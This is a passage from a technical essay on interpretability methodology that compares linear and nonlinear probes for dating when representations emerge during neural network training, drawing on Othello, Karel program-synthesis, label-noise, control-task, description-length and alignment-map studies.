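where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Accuracy starts at 50%, crosses 75% near step 674 and crosses 90% near step 1,282. The signal grows at the same rate throughout, so no event in the network separates the two dates.

Now suppose that a nonlinear probe can draw on extra evidence that makes its signal-to-noise ratio twice as large at every step. Its accuracy is Φ(t/500), and each of its onsets comes in half the time:

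| Threshold | Nonlinear onset | Linear onset | Onset gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 337 | 674 | 337 |
| 90% | 641 | 1,282 | 641 |
| 99% | 1,163 | 2,326 | 1,163 |

The gap at 99% is more than three times the gap at 75%. In this example, both signals were present from the start of training and grew steadily. No change around step 1,500 turned a nonlinear representation into a linear one, though a researcher who saw only the last row might look for one. The ratio between the onsets is 2 at every threshold, so here it is more informative than the difference, but this follows from the simple growth rule. In a real network, it's safer to compare the whole curves.

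Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, found a similar effect when dating by layer instead of by training step. They probed six finished language models for the misconception behind a wrong answer to a maths question, and for whether an answer was correct. For each label, they found the first layer where the probe reached a given share of its total improvement over chance. At shares of 60, 70 and 80%, the misconception probe got there at an earlier layer than the correctness probe in all six models. At 90%, the order reversed in two of them. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the misconception probe reached the 80% mark about a third of the way through the layers but reached the 90% mark only at the last layer, because its accuracy kept rising slowly.

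### When a linear probe does better

The guaranteed order applies to the best probe of each type, but researchers have only the probes they trained. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that for neural networks it may not be possible to find the best member of a family, so researchers train one on a sample and measure its loss on held-out data. A nonlinear probe trained this way can do worse than a linear one on the same activations.

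Limited data is one cause, because a richer family can fit more accidental patterns in its training examples. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimated V-information by a sum of two terms, one of which grows with the complexity of the family. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

Pimentel and colleagues saw how large the effect can be when they compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they identify the word. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, including Turkish, where it was 0.13 bits lower even with nearly 38,000 training words. They attributed these results, which contradict the theory,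 to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set.

The misconception study has a comparison between linear and nonlinear probes on two datasets. Kavuri and colleagues trained logistic regression and an MLP with 128 hidden units on each of the six models, once with the answer option shown and once with only the question. They scored the probes by macro-F1, an average of F1 over the classes:

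| Dataset | Labelled examples | MLP ahead | MLP score minus linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (23 classes) | 565 | 1 of 12 comparisons | −0.024 to +0.012 |
| Mathematical concepts (25 classes) | 15,384 | 12 of 12 comparisons | +0.007 to +0.032 |

Overfitting would produce this pattern. For Gemma-2-2B, the linear probe has about 53,000 weights and the MLP about 298,000, but each training run on the smaller dataset had only about 450 examples. Kavuri and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible reason the MLP did poorly.

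The two datasets differ in their questions and labels as well as their size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sample size. The larger dataset also has fewer independent examples than its size suggests, because it contains four wrong answers to each of 3,846 questions, and all four carry the same label. When the probe sees only the question, the four examples are identical. Scores on the smaller dataset varied by up to 0.09 between test folds, far more than the differences between probes. Training both probes on 565 examples drawn from the larger dataset would be a cleaner test.

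More data does not always put the MLP ahead. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared logistic regression with a 20-unit MLP at detecting, from BERT's activations, whether two words in a sentence had been swapped. Even with about 65,600 training examples and 16,400 test examples, they could not statistically distinguish the two probes, though they could when the task was predicting sentence length. The nesting argument permits a tie on a large sample, and one would expect a tie if the extra hidden layer added little. An ideal linear probe cannot beat an ideal MLP, so a clear win for the linear probe must come from how the probes were trained or from sampling error.

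*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where linear probes outperformed MLPs. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that controls robot arms from images and instructions. The researchers used its activations to predict how its own encoding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. Linear probes explained more of the variance than MLPs in 42 of 48 comparisons. The difference was significant at the 95% confidence level in 13 comparisons, all favoring linear probes.

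Molinari and colleagues took this as some evidence that the model represents these changes linearly. But an ideal MLP would at least have tied, so the linear probes' significant wins show that the MLPs were not trained well enough. The wins are compatible with a linear representation, but also with a nonlinear component that the MLPs had too little data to learn. The MLPs' hidden layer was twice as wide as the 4,096-number input, while the data came from only 400 episodes of robot movement. The researchers acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged the MLPs. They argue against undertraining because the probes scored higher on training data than on test data, but overfitting produces the same pattern.

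Even with plentiful data, optimization can leave an MLP probe less accurate than a linear one. An MLP can get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the linear probe it could have represented, whereas a linear probe has no such optima. Both probes are also trained to minimize cross-entropy rather than maximize accuracy, so either can fall well short of the best accuracy in its family, as linear probes did on the black and white labels.

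Regularization, which penalizes large weights or otherwise discourages overfitting, adds another difference. Kavuri and colleagues gave their linear probe a fixed penalty on squared weights. They trained their MLP with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off hidden units during training), and stopped after exactly 20 passes through the data. Molinari and colleagues penalized the absolute size of the linear probe's weights. Under such settings, an MLP may be penalized differently from a linear probe for the same prediction rule, so the rules that training a linear probe can effectively reach may no longer be a subset of those that training an MLP can.

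These errors also shift the measured onset. If the nonlinear probe has no extra evidence to use in the earlier example, where the signal grows as t/1000, the linear probe is already the best possible and the true gap is zero. If overfitting lowers the MLP's accuracy by two percentage points, the MLP reaches 90% only when an ideal probe would reach 92%, near step 1,405, about 120 steps after the linear probe. At a threshold of 97%, the same two points delay it by about 445 steps, because accuracy rises more slowly near the top. The measured gap is negative in both cases, even though the representation is equally available to both probes.

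A poorly trained linear probe has the opposite effect, making the gap look longer than it is. Li and colleagues' linear probe and Nanda and colleagues' differ by almost five points, which suggests that errors of this size are realistic.

Researchers can ensure that the nonlinear probe does at least as well as the linear one on a validation set by building the linear probe into it. They can add a direct linear path from the activations to the scores, start it from the trained linear probe with the hidden layer's contribution set to zero, and keep later changes only if they improve validation accuracy. The linear probe could still score slightly higher on fresh test data. To check whether the gap still depends on the amount of probe training data, they can train both probes on increasing numbers of examples at each checkpoint and see whether the two onsets stop moving.

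## What happens when both kinds of probe are run throughout training?

Few studies have trained both linear and nonlinear probes at a series of checkpoints. Jin and Rinard's study, where a model writes programs for a robot on a grid, is the closest to the Othello case. Their three probes ended at very different accuracies but improved over the same part of training. An onset gap in their data would therefore come mainly from the difference in accuracy and the choice of threshold, and much less from one probe starting to work earlier.

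### The robot's hidden state

The programs use a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8 by 8 grid containing obstacles and markers. The robot can move forward one square, turn right, turn left, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training example has five starting grids, the five grids a program turns them into, and then the program, which has six to ten operations and no loops or conditions. The model has 350 million parameters and learned only to predict the next token. For each test problem, it received five new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned each starting grid into the other grid in its pair. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct.

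The text omits the intermediate grids, so a reader has to work out the robot's state from the program. For example, if the robot starts facing north and the program begins with a right turn, a move and another right turn, the robot is then one square east of its starting square, facing south. Jin and Rinard measured the robot's position as its offset from the starting square. They scored each probe by the geometric mean of its accuracies for position, direction and whether an obstacle is directly ahead.

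Each probe's input is the average of the model's activations over all its layers, a vector of 1,024 numbers. An average is a weighted sum, so an ideal linear probe given every layer separately would do at least as well. The linear scores may therefore understate how much a linear probe could recover from this model.

### Different heights, similar timing

All three probes reached their lowest accuracy in the same phase, between 50% and 75% of the way through training, and then rose steadily to the end. During the last quarter of training, the share of correct programs also climbed from 25% to over 90%. Jin and Rinard regressed this share on each probe's accuracy over the second half of training:

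| Probe | Hidden units | Final accuracy | R² with share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 63.2% | 0.904 |
| One-layer MLP | 256 | 79.1% | 0.886 |
| Two-layer MLP | 256, then 1,024 | 82.3% | 0.821 |

R² measures how well a straight line relates two quantities, however steep the line is, so the linear probe can have the lowest accuracy and still track the model's performance most closely. The linear probe's curve and the two-layer MLP's both correlate strongly with the model's performance, so they must also correlate with each other. Given the R² values, that correlation must be at least 0.73.

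This would be hard to reconcile with a linear probe that stayed flat while the MLPs improved and then caught up at the end, but it doesn't rule out a shorter delay. The second half of training has only about nine snapshots, 4,000 steps apart, all from a single training run. Any two curves that rise over the same period will also correlate to some extent, even if one starts a few thousand steps before the other.

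Dating these curves by a fixed threshold would still produce large gaps. The linear probe never reaches 70%, and only the two-layer MLP reaches 80%. Such gaps can appear even when the timing is identical. Suppose all three probes begin their final rise from 50% at the same checkpoint and have completed the same fraction of it at every later checkpoint. (The 50% is invented, but the final accuracies are real.) The two-layer MLP crosses 70% when it is 62% of the way through its rise, and the one-layer MLP when it is 69% of the way through. At a threshold of 60%, the MLPs cross about a third of the way through, and the linear probe crosses three quarters of the way through.

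In one test, the choice of probe also determined whether Jin and Rinard found evidence that the model's activations reflect what it is about to write. They trained probes to predict the robot's state two operations ahead, before the model had written those operations. Repeating the current state would be right 75.6% of the time. Only the two-layer MLP beat this baseline, with 77.3%. The one-layer MLP reached 72.5% and the linear probe 60.1%.

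### Why the linear probe does worse

The difference in height comes mostly from one feature. These are the final accuracies after the fifth operation, the latest point at which the robot's state can't have appeared in the training text, since every training program had at least six operations:

| Feature | Linear | One-layer MLP | Two-layer MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 51.5% | 79.7% | 87.1% |
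| Position | 60.1% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Obstacle ahead | 76.0% | 80.2% | 80.4% |

The linear probe is almost 36 points behind the two-layer MLP on direction, but only about four points behind on an obstacle ahead. If it read direction as well as the MLP does, its combined score here would rise from about 62% to 74%, compared with the MLP's 81%. The MLP's second hidden layer also helps almost only with direction.

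Direction may present the same kind of problem as black and white in Othello. The robot's direction depends on the way it faced at the start and how far it has turned since. If robots could only start facing north or south, and could only have turned halfway round or not at all, a robot would face north if it started north and hadn't turned, or started south and had turned halfway. This is XOR, which a linear probe could not compute from separate signals for the starting direction and the turn. The position label is already relative, because it is measured from the starting square. The corresponding label for direction would be how far the robot has turned since the start, but Jin and Rinard did not use it.

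A missing XOR is probably not the whole explanation. After one operation, the linear probe got the direction right only 46.7% of the time, against 89.1% for the two-layer MLP. In a random program, always answering with the starting direction would be right about 60% of the time, because only two of the five possible operations are turns. Unless the model's own programs contain more turns than that, the linear probe was failing to read even the starting direction reliably.

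The table of features also shows an unexpected jump in the linear probe's accuracy for direction, from 51.5% to 59.9% at the sixth operation, while the two-layer MLP's accuracy barely changes. The training text does show the robot's state after six or more operations, as the result of a complete program, and Jin and Rinard think the model partly recalls these results. They suggest it stores recalled states in a form that simple probes can read more easily. If so, some of the linear probe's accuracy comes from the model recalling results rather than following the program.

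High accuracy on a feature can also mean little if the feature rarely changes. The linear probe gets the robot's position right 85.0% of the time after one operation and 60.1% after five. Only one operation in five moves the robot, so in random programs, guessing that it hasn't moved after one operation would be right at least 80% of the time.

These per-feature results describe only the finished model, so they help explain why the curves end at different heights but don't show whether direction became readable later in training than position.

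### Unreliable early readings

In the first half of training, the probes' accuracies were noisy and sometimes high, although only about 10% of the model's programs were correct. The model's own output caused this. About 20% of the way through training, it answered every task with the same program, which consisted of nine instructions to pick up a marker. A robot running this program never moves or turns, so its offset is always zero, and its direction and the square in front of it are the same as in the starting grid. A probe can score well on such data even if the model isn't tracking the robot.

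Between 50% and 75% of the way through training, the model's programs became much more varied, and the probes' accuracies fell to their lowest point. The probes now had a harder task, so this fall does not show that the model lost information. A rule that dates emergence to the first checkpoint above a threshold could pick one from the early phase, when the model was repeating itself. The three-checkpoint rule that guards against chance results would not prevent this if the repetition lasted several checkpoints.

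Using the same inputs at every checkpoint avoids this problem. Jin and Rinard did a version of this by running the model on the dataset's original programs instead of its own. Until about the last quarter of training, the linear probe read the robot's state better on these programs than on the model's own. By the end, all three probes did better on the model's own programs.

Agents that learn by trial and error raise the same difficulty. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to track an agent through training on the puzzle game Sokoban. The probes predict features that depend on the agent's later actions, so each checkpoint needs its own data, from 1,000 training episodes and 500 test episodes played by that version of the agent. A change in probe accuracy can therefore reflect changes in the agent's behaviour as well as in its network.

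### The same programs with different meanings

A high score could also mean that the model stored only the starting grids and a list of operations, and that the probe learned to run the program. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. To test it, they kept the model's programs and activations but changed what the operations mean. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would have gone under the new meanings.

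If the activations hold only a list of operations, a probe should be able to learn the new meanings about as well as the real ones. If they already encode the robot's real state, a probe for the new meanings has to convert that state into a different one, which should be harder.

They tried two sets of new meanings. The "flip" version swaps left and right turns. In the "adversarial" version, every operation changes: picking up a marker becomes a right turn, putting one down becomes a left turn, a right turn becomes a move, a left turn becomes a right turn, and a move becomes a left turn. These are the final accuracies for the current state:

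| Probe | Real meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All three probes did worse with the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard rejected the hypothesis that the activations hold only a record of the program. But the two-layer MLP reached 76.1% on these adversarial meanings, which the model had never been trained on, well above the linear probe's 63.2% on the real ones. A probe of this size can evidently compute much of the answer itself, so its 82.3% on the real meanings can't all be credited to the model.

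The drops don't measure exactly how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the model, either. When there are no obstacles, swapping left and right just mirrors the robot's path, so a capable probe could read the real state from the model and mirror it. A small drop is therefore compatible with a model that tracks the robot perfectly.

In the adversarial version, four of the five operations turn the robot, compared with two in the real language, so the robot's direction is harder to work out even from a plain list of operations. Some of the 6 to 12 points lost there may come from this extra difficulty. The flip version is a fairer comparison because it leaves the number of turns unchanged, but its drops are smaller, at 5.9 points for the linear probe and 1.7 for the two-layer MLP.

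The prompt also shows the grids the program is supposed to produce. If the program is correct, those grids contain the robot's real final state. A probe that picked up this information from the activations would do better on the real meanings than on the flipped ones, even if the model had not followed the program step by step.

Jin and Rinard also ran the experiment with these result grids blanked out, feeding the model the original programs. Accuracy for the state one operation back stayed fairly high, at 60.5% for the linear probe and 82.5% for the two-layer MLP. But the drop under the flip version shrank to 0.7 points for the linear probe and 0.1 for the two-layer MLP, from 4.5 and 1.7 with the result grids visible. Blanking the grids may not explain the whole difference, because the two conditions used different programs and the model had never seen blank results in training. Still,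 the comparison suggests that much of the flip result depended on the visible grids.

The adversarial drop remained large without the result grids, at 9.1 points for the linear probe and 4.8 for the two-layer MLP. It also grew over the second half of training, closely following the share of correct programs, with an R² of at least 0.84 for every probe. The programs came from the same dataset throughout, so the extra difficulty of the adversarial meanings was constant and can't by itself explain the growth. The model's activations must have changed in a way that favoured the real meanings. The model may have increasingly computed the robot's state, or it may have kept a clearer record of the program, which helped probes more with the real meanings because they were easier to predict.

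The most useful quantity for dating emergence is the difference between the real score and the altered (flip) score at each checkpoint. In the main experiment, subtracting the flip score removes the early high readings, because probes can learn either version equally well when the model keeps writing the same program. For all three probes, the difference is near zero in the middle phase and becomes clearly positive around the last quarter of training. The subtraction reverses the probes' ranking, so the linear probe now has the largest difference, but the three still roughly agree on the timing.

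### Networks that memorize wrong labels

In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) ran linear and nonlinear probes throughout the training of image classifiers. The probes predict an image's true class, not the state of a hidden board or robot, in networks trained on data with 20% to 100% of the labels replaced at random. These networks usually get better at classifying new images for a few epochs (passes through the training data), then get worse as they memorize the wrong labels. The researchers wanted to know whether the hidden layers keep the information that the outputs lose.

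Their nonlinear probe, called MASC, is not an MLP. For each class, it takes the activations of the training images with that label and finds the directions that account for 99% of their variation. These directions span a subspace through the origin. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activations x. Ketha and Ramaswamy proved that this amounts to choosing the class c with the largest value of

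(x · p₁)² + … + (x · pₖ)²,

where p₁ to pₖ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace for class c. The squares make the probe quadratic. They compared it with a linear probe, VeLPIC, which keeps only one direction v for each class and chooses the largest x · v, and with ordinary logistic regression.

In this comparison, the nonlinear probe, MASC, can do worse than the linear one, VeLPIC. MASC gives x and −x the same label because its squared terms are the same for both, while VeLPIC can tell them apart. MASC therefore can't copy every linear probe, as an MLP can. VeLPIC beat MASC in many layers, especially when a large share of the labels was wrong.

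The experiments covered seven combinations of network and dataset, with checkpoints every two epochs up to epoch 20 and less often after that. In most of them, MASC's accuracy rose early in training along with the network's. Logistic regression on at least one or two layers did the same in most networks. The probes differed more after the early peak. As the network's accuracy fell, MASC usually fell less and levelled off higher, and VeLPIC often levelled off higher still. Logistic regression tended to follow the network down or settle at a lower level than MASC and VeLPIC.

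VeLPIC and logistic regression are both linear probes, so linearity can't explain why their results diverge. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression does worse because it is trained to minimize errors on labels, many of which are wrong. VeLPIC only summarizes each class's activations. Researchers who used logistic regression as their only linear probe could therefore mistake an effect of the fitting method for a loss of linearly readable information.

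The main exception was the image network ResNet-18. MASC did much better than VeLPIC in its two earliest layers, but training did not produce this advantage. MASC's accuracy was roughly flat from epoch 0 in the first layer and rose only slightly in the second. When many labels were wrong, MASC on the untrained network was already more accurate than the network itself ever became. Any threshold below MASC's starting accuracy would put the nonlinear onset at epoch 0. These layers have 16,384 activations per image, more than any others in the study, which Ketha and Ramaswamy think may help MASC.

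In their results, as in Jin and Rinard's, the early rise mostly happened at about the same time for the different probes. The results also show that the ranking of the probes' scores can change from one layer to the next, and that nonlinear probes can score much higher than linear ones before the network has learned anything.

### An early comparison from 2020

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, nearly made this comparison but used nonlinear probes only on finished networks. In one experiment, they trained small networks on lists of 32 binary numbers. Half of each list contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard one, the XOR of two inputs. Each feature matched the correct answer only some of the time.

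In one experiment, linear probes tracked both features during training. The easy feature agreed with the answer 65% of the time and the hard one 90%. Before training, a linear probe could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but could not read the hard one. The easy feature first became more readable, then less so as the network learned the hard one. A linear probe can therefore date when a network computes an XOR and stores the result in linear form.

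On finished networks, probes with one hidden layer of 64 units did only slightly better than linear probes trained on the same 2,048 examples. They could not recover the hard feature well when the network had come to rely on the easy one, even though such a probe can easily learn an XOR of two clean signals.

Noise in the signals may be one reason. The researchers could read single inputs from the network with about 80% accuracy. If a probe has to combine two such readings and their errors are independent, it gets the XOR right when both are right or both are wrong:

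0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

A nonlinear probe can compute a missing feature from its parts, but only as well as it can read those parts. Hermann and Lampinen's comparison covers accuracy only at the end of training, so it gives no evidence about which probe would have succeeded first.

### Training curves from linear probes alone

Most other studies that follow a hidden state through training use only linear probes. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) gives the usual reason. The position on a chessboard is not a linear function of the moves, and a linear probe has little capacity, so if the probe succeeds, the model must have computed the position from the moves. This is a good reason to trust a linear probe when it succeeds, but it doesn't help explain why the probe's accuracy rises late in training or declines.

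In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe for whether a statement is true abruptly began to work after about 7,500 training batches, long after the model had memorized the facts perfectly. The model may have started to represent truth only then, or it may have done so earlier in a form the linear probe could not detect. A nonlinear probe on the same checkpoints could help distinguish these possibilities if it came with a control like Jin and Rinard's.

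In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers trained six-layer transformers on the behaviour of agents in a grid world and used linear probes to read the agents' current subgoals, which were not labelled in the data. The probes' average accuracy over ten training runs fell when the models had trained for more than 100,000 steps. Without the accuracy of nonlinear probes over the same period, it's unclear whether the models lost this information or only changed its format. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) also tracks linear probes for maze walls across layers and through training.

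The evidence on larger language models has the same gap. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and asked for the task paired with one name. Over training, a linear probe on a middle layer became better at reading the right task in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but showed no clear trend in the two smaller ones. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the difference between the best layer and the last layer also grew during training, to about 32 percentage points. The choice of layer can therefore affect the measured onset as much as the choice of probe. The nonlinear evidence on Pythia comes from Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps, which test interventions instead of probing for a label.

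Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained linear probes and MLPs with 128 hidden units on models of several Othello variants and of a simulated world of moving discs. They probed the models after 780,000 training steps, so their results describe only the finished representation. Running the same probes on earlier checkpoints would provide the missing curves of probe performance over training for Othello.

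Even two linear readings of the same activations can give different dates. A language model's output matrix is also linear, and it can reveal a distinction later than a linear probe does, as in He and colleagues' results on singular and plural subjects. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but "are" became more probable when the researchers applied the output matrix from the end of training to the same activations.

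He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. When it learned faster, the model's answers caught up with the linear probe sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. In this case, the gap between the probe's date and the model's depended on how quickly the output matrix learned to read the representation.

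## Could the early nonlinear signal be the probe's own work?

Part of the early nonlinear signal could be the probe's own work. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible nonlinear map to an untrained language model and made the model appear to carry out an algorithm it had never learned. But the small MLP probe that Li and colleagues used on Othello failed on an untrained network, so it can't have computed the board from just any record of the moves. It's still possible that the network computes part of the board and the probe computes the rest.

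### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word has which tag. They called this a *control task*, and defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

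On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe and an MLP both tagged about 97% of words correctly. The linear probe's selectivity was about 26 points, but the MLP's was under 5, which means the MLP learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Probes on the second layer tagged slightly less accurately than those on the first but were more selective.

To date a representation this way, researchers would train each probe twice at every checkpoint, once on the real labels and once on the random ones, and look for the first checkpoint at which selectivity crosses a threshold. They would need to repeat the control at each checkpoint because memorizing gets easier or harder as the activations change. Suppose accuracy on the real labels is 90% at two checkpoints, while accuracy on the random ones falls from 85% to 60%. Selectivity then rises from 5 to 30 points, although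 the probe predicts the real labels no better than before. The only change may be that the network no longer keeps each word's identity distinct.

Control tasks suit the problem that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suspected in untrained language models, where probes may memorize which random vector belongs to which word. They are harder to apply to Othello, which has only 60 possible moves. If a researcher ties the random labels to the last move, and the activations contain that move as one of 60 linearly independent vectors, a linear probe can assign those vectors any labels. Both the linear and nonlinear probes would then score close to 100% on the control task, and selectivity would be about zero or negative even for a network that represented the board perfectly.

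Tying the labels to the whole list of moves has the opposite problem. Long random games almost never repeat, so no probe could predict the labels for held-out games, and selectivity would just be accuracy on the real task minus chance. Tying the labels to the last two moves would be a better compromise, since there are up to 3,540 such pairs, too many for a linear probe on 512 activations to fit arbitrary labels to.

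Random labels, even well-chosen ones, test only memorization. The worry about Othello is that the probe itself learns the rule for flipping discs, which would carry over to new games. Random labels follow no rule, so a probe that fails on them could still learn how discs flip. Jin and Rinard's altered meanings are a better control because a program still has a definite result under the new meanings, which a probe can learn to compute.

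### The cost of learning to read

A probe that has to compute the answer itself usually needs more examples to learn from. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, included this need for data in the probe's score. They imagined a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

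In one version, called online coding, the sender transmits a first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the code for the next block. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far before each new block. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

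where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

Suppose the labels are the colours of 10,000 discs, with black and white equally common, and the first block has 100 examples. At one checkpoint, the probe needs only 0.2 bits per label as soon as it has seen the first block. The total is

100 + 9,900 × 0.2 = 2,080 bits.

At an earlier checkpoint, the probe can only guess until it has seen 5,000 examples, and then also needs 0.2 bits per label. The total is

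5,000 + 5,000 × 0.2 = 6,000 bits.

A probe trained on all the examples could be equally accurate at both checkpoints, so a plot of accuracy would not show the difference. Voita and Titov found that accuracy could be similar for real and random labels, and for trained and untrained language models, even when the description lengths clearly differed.

To date the emergence of a representation, researchers would use the same examples and blocks at every checkpoint. The onset would be the first checkpoint at which L falls below a chosen fraction of the 10,000 bits needed to encode the labels without a probe. This would give a later onset for an MLP probe that needs thousands of examples to learn the flips.

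It would also give a later onset for a representation that is real but complicated. If the network computes the board and stores it nonlinearly, a probe may still need many examples to learn the format. A long code shows that the board is hard to read, but not whether the network or the probe computes it.

### An algorithm found in an untrained network

Sutter and colleagues used a more demanding test than decoding a label from a network's activations. They changed part of the activations and checked whether the network's answer changed as a proposed algorithm would require. Interpretability researchers have hoped such tests would avoid the weaknesses of probes, because success depends on the network's output.

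Their main language task is to complete a sentence about two people. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model must complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. If the order is ABBA, as here, it outputs the first name. If the order is ABAB, it outputs the second. The test works as follows:

1. Run the network on this sentence and on another one whose names follow the ABAB order.
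2. Pass both sets of activations at a middle layer through an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. The researchers reserve half of the new numbers for the name order.
3. Copy the reserved numbers from the second sentence into the first.
4. Apply the map in reverse, put the resulting activations back into the network and let it finish.
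5. Check the answer. The first sentence now has the ABAB order as far as the algorithm is concerned, so the network should say "Kristi" instead of "Juana".

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of held-out cases in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The researchers train the alignment map to maximize this share, with the network's own weights fixed. A linear map can only rotate or reflect the activations. Their nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks with up to 8 layers.

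They applied these maps to checkpoints of Pythia-410M, which starts to learn the task only at around step 3,000:

| Alignment map | Interchange-intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Near perfect at every checkpoint, including the untrained model |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
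| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The 8-layer map would put the onset at step 0, thousands of steps before the model can do the task. A random network has not learned to compare the order of names, so the map must be supplying most of the algorithm. It can compute the name order from whatever information about the sentence the activations contain. When mapping back, it can then produce activations that happen to make the network output the right name.

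The training curves suggest that this was hard to learn. On an untrained Pythia-31M, the map's loss stayed level between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. With Sutter and colleagues' batch size, that drop came during the second pass through a million training cases. The same map could have perfect final accuracy and a very long description length.

The result also holds outside language models. A small network with three layers of 16 units receives two pairs of vectors and must output true if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached over 80% on the first layer before the network was trained. As training went on, simpler maps gradually did better.

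Sutter and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same result but involve different intermediate steps. The researchers trained a network to follow the first formula. At the layer trained to store the intermediate steps, a linear map scored almost perfectly for the first formula and about 75% for the second. In a network trained on the second formula, a linear map scored about 65% for the first. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both formulas in both networks, so their scores could not show which formula a network was using.

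### What the theorem assumes

Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect alignment map exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which is true of text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
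- The network already solves the task.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem does not cover the untrained networks. Their high scores are experimental results that the proof does not predict or explain.

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting because it depends on perfect information about the activations and the network. The maps in their experiments worked on new sentences, but those sentences used the same names as the training sentences.

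When the maps were tested on names they had not been trained on, none worked on the untrained Pythia-410M. On the fully trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map was reasonably accurate. The maps for the untrained model had evidently relied on details of particular names, while those for the trained model used something that applied to names in general.

A researcher could use this test for dating by running it at every checkpoint and taking the first success as the onset, which would rule out step 0 for the 8-layer map. Sutter and colleagues ran it only on the untrained and fully trained models, so it's unknown whether the nonlinear map would pass before, at or after step 3,000. An equivalent test for Othello would need more care, because a probe that had learned the flipping rule might apply it correctly to new kinds of games.

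Trusting only the linear map may not solve the problem. Its accuracy follows the model's own performance, and Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust it for that reason, but they said they could not justify doing so formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so it may also supply part of the answer itself.

### How much of the board the moves give away

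A probe can also score well by using simple cues in the input, without having to compute much. Garg proposes comparing every score with a *floor*, the accuracy reachable from a stated set of simple input features, and a *ceiling*, the accuracy reachable from the full input. The distance between them is the *headroom*. The share of it that a probe recovers is

(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

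In Othello, the ceiling is 100% because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on which features the researcher allows. Garg tried three sets, each containing the one before, and trained classifiers on them without using Othello-GPT at all. These are the results for black and white labels:

| Features | Floor | Headroom recovered, nonlinear probe | Headroom recovered, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
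| Move number and position of the square | 62% | 72% | 33% |
| Also whether a player used the square in the last four moves, and its distance from the last move | 66% | 68% | 24% |
| Also who placed the disc, and how many moves ago | 80% | 45% | −30% |

The last set describes the board as it would be if discs never flipped. The linear probe's 74.5% is below this floor, so it is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the floor is similar, at 81%, but the linear probe reaches 98.6% and recovers 92% of the headroom. A linear classifier trained directly on the placement features reached only 80% for these labels, so the probe can't have reached 98.6% just by combining those features linearly.

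The nonlinear probe's 45% is probably too low. Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square and treats the accuracies as lower bounds. On the same finished network, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe reached 98.3% accuracy, which would be roughly 90% of the headroom if the floor stayed at 80%.

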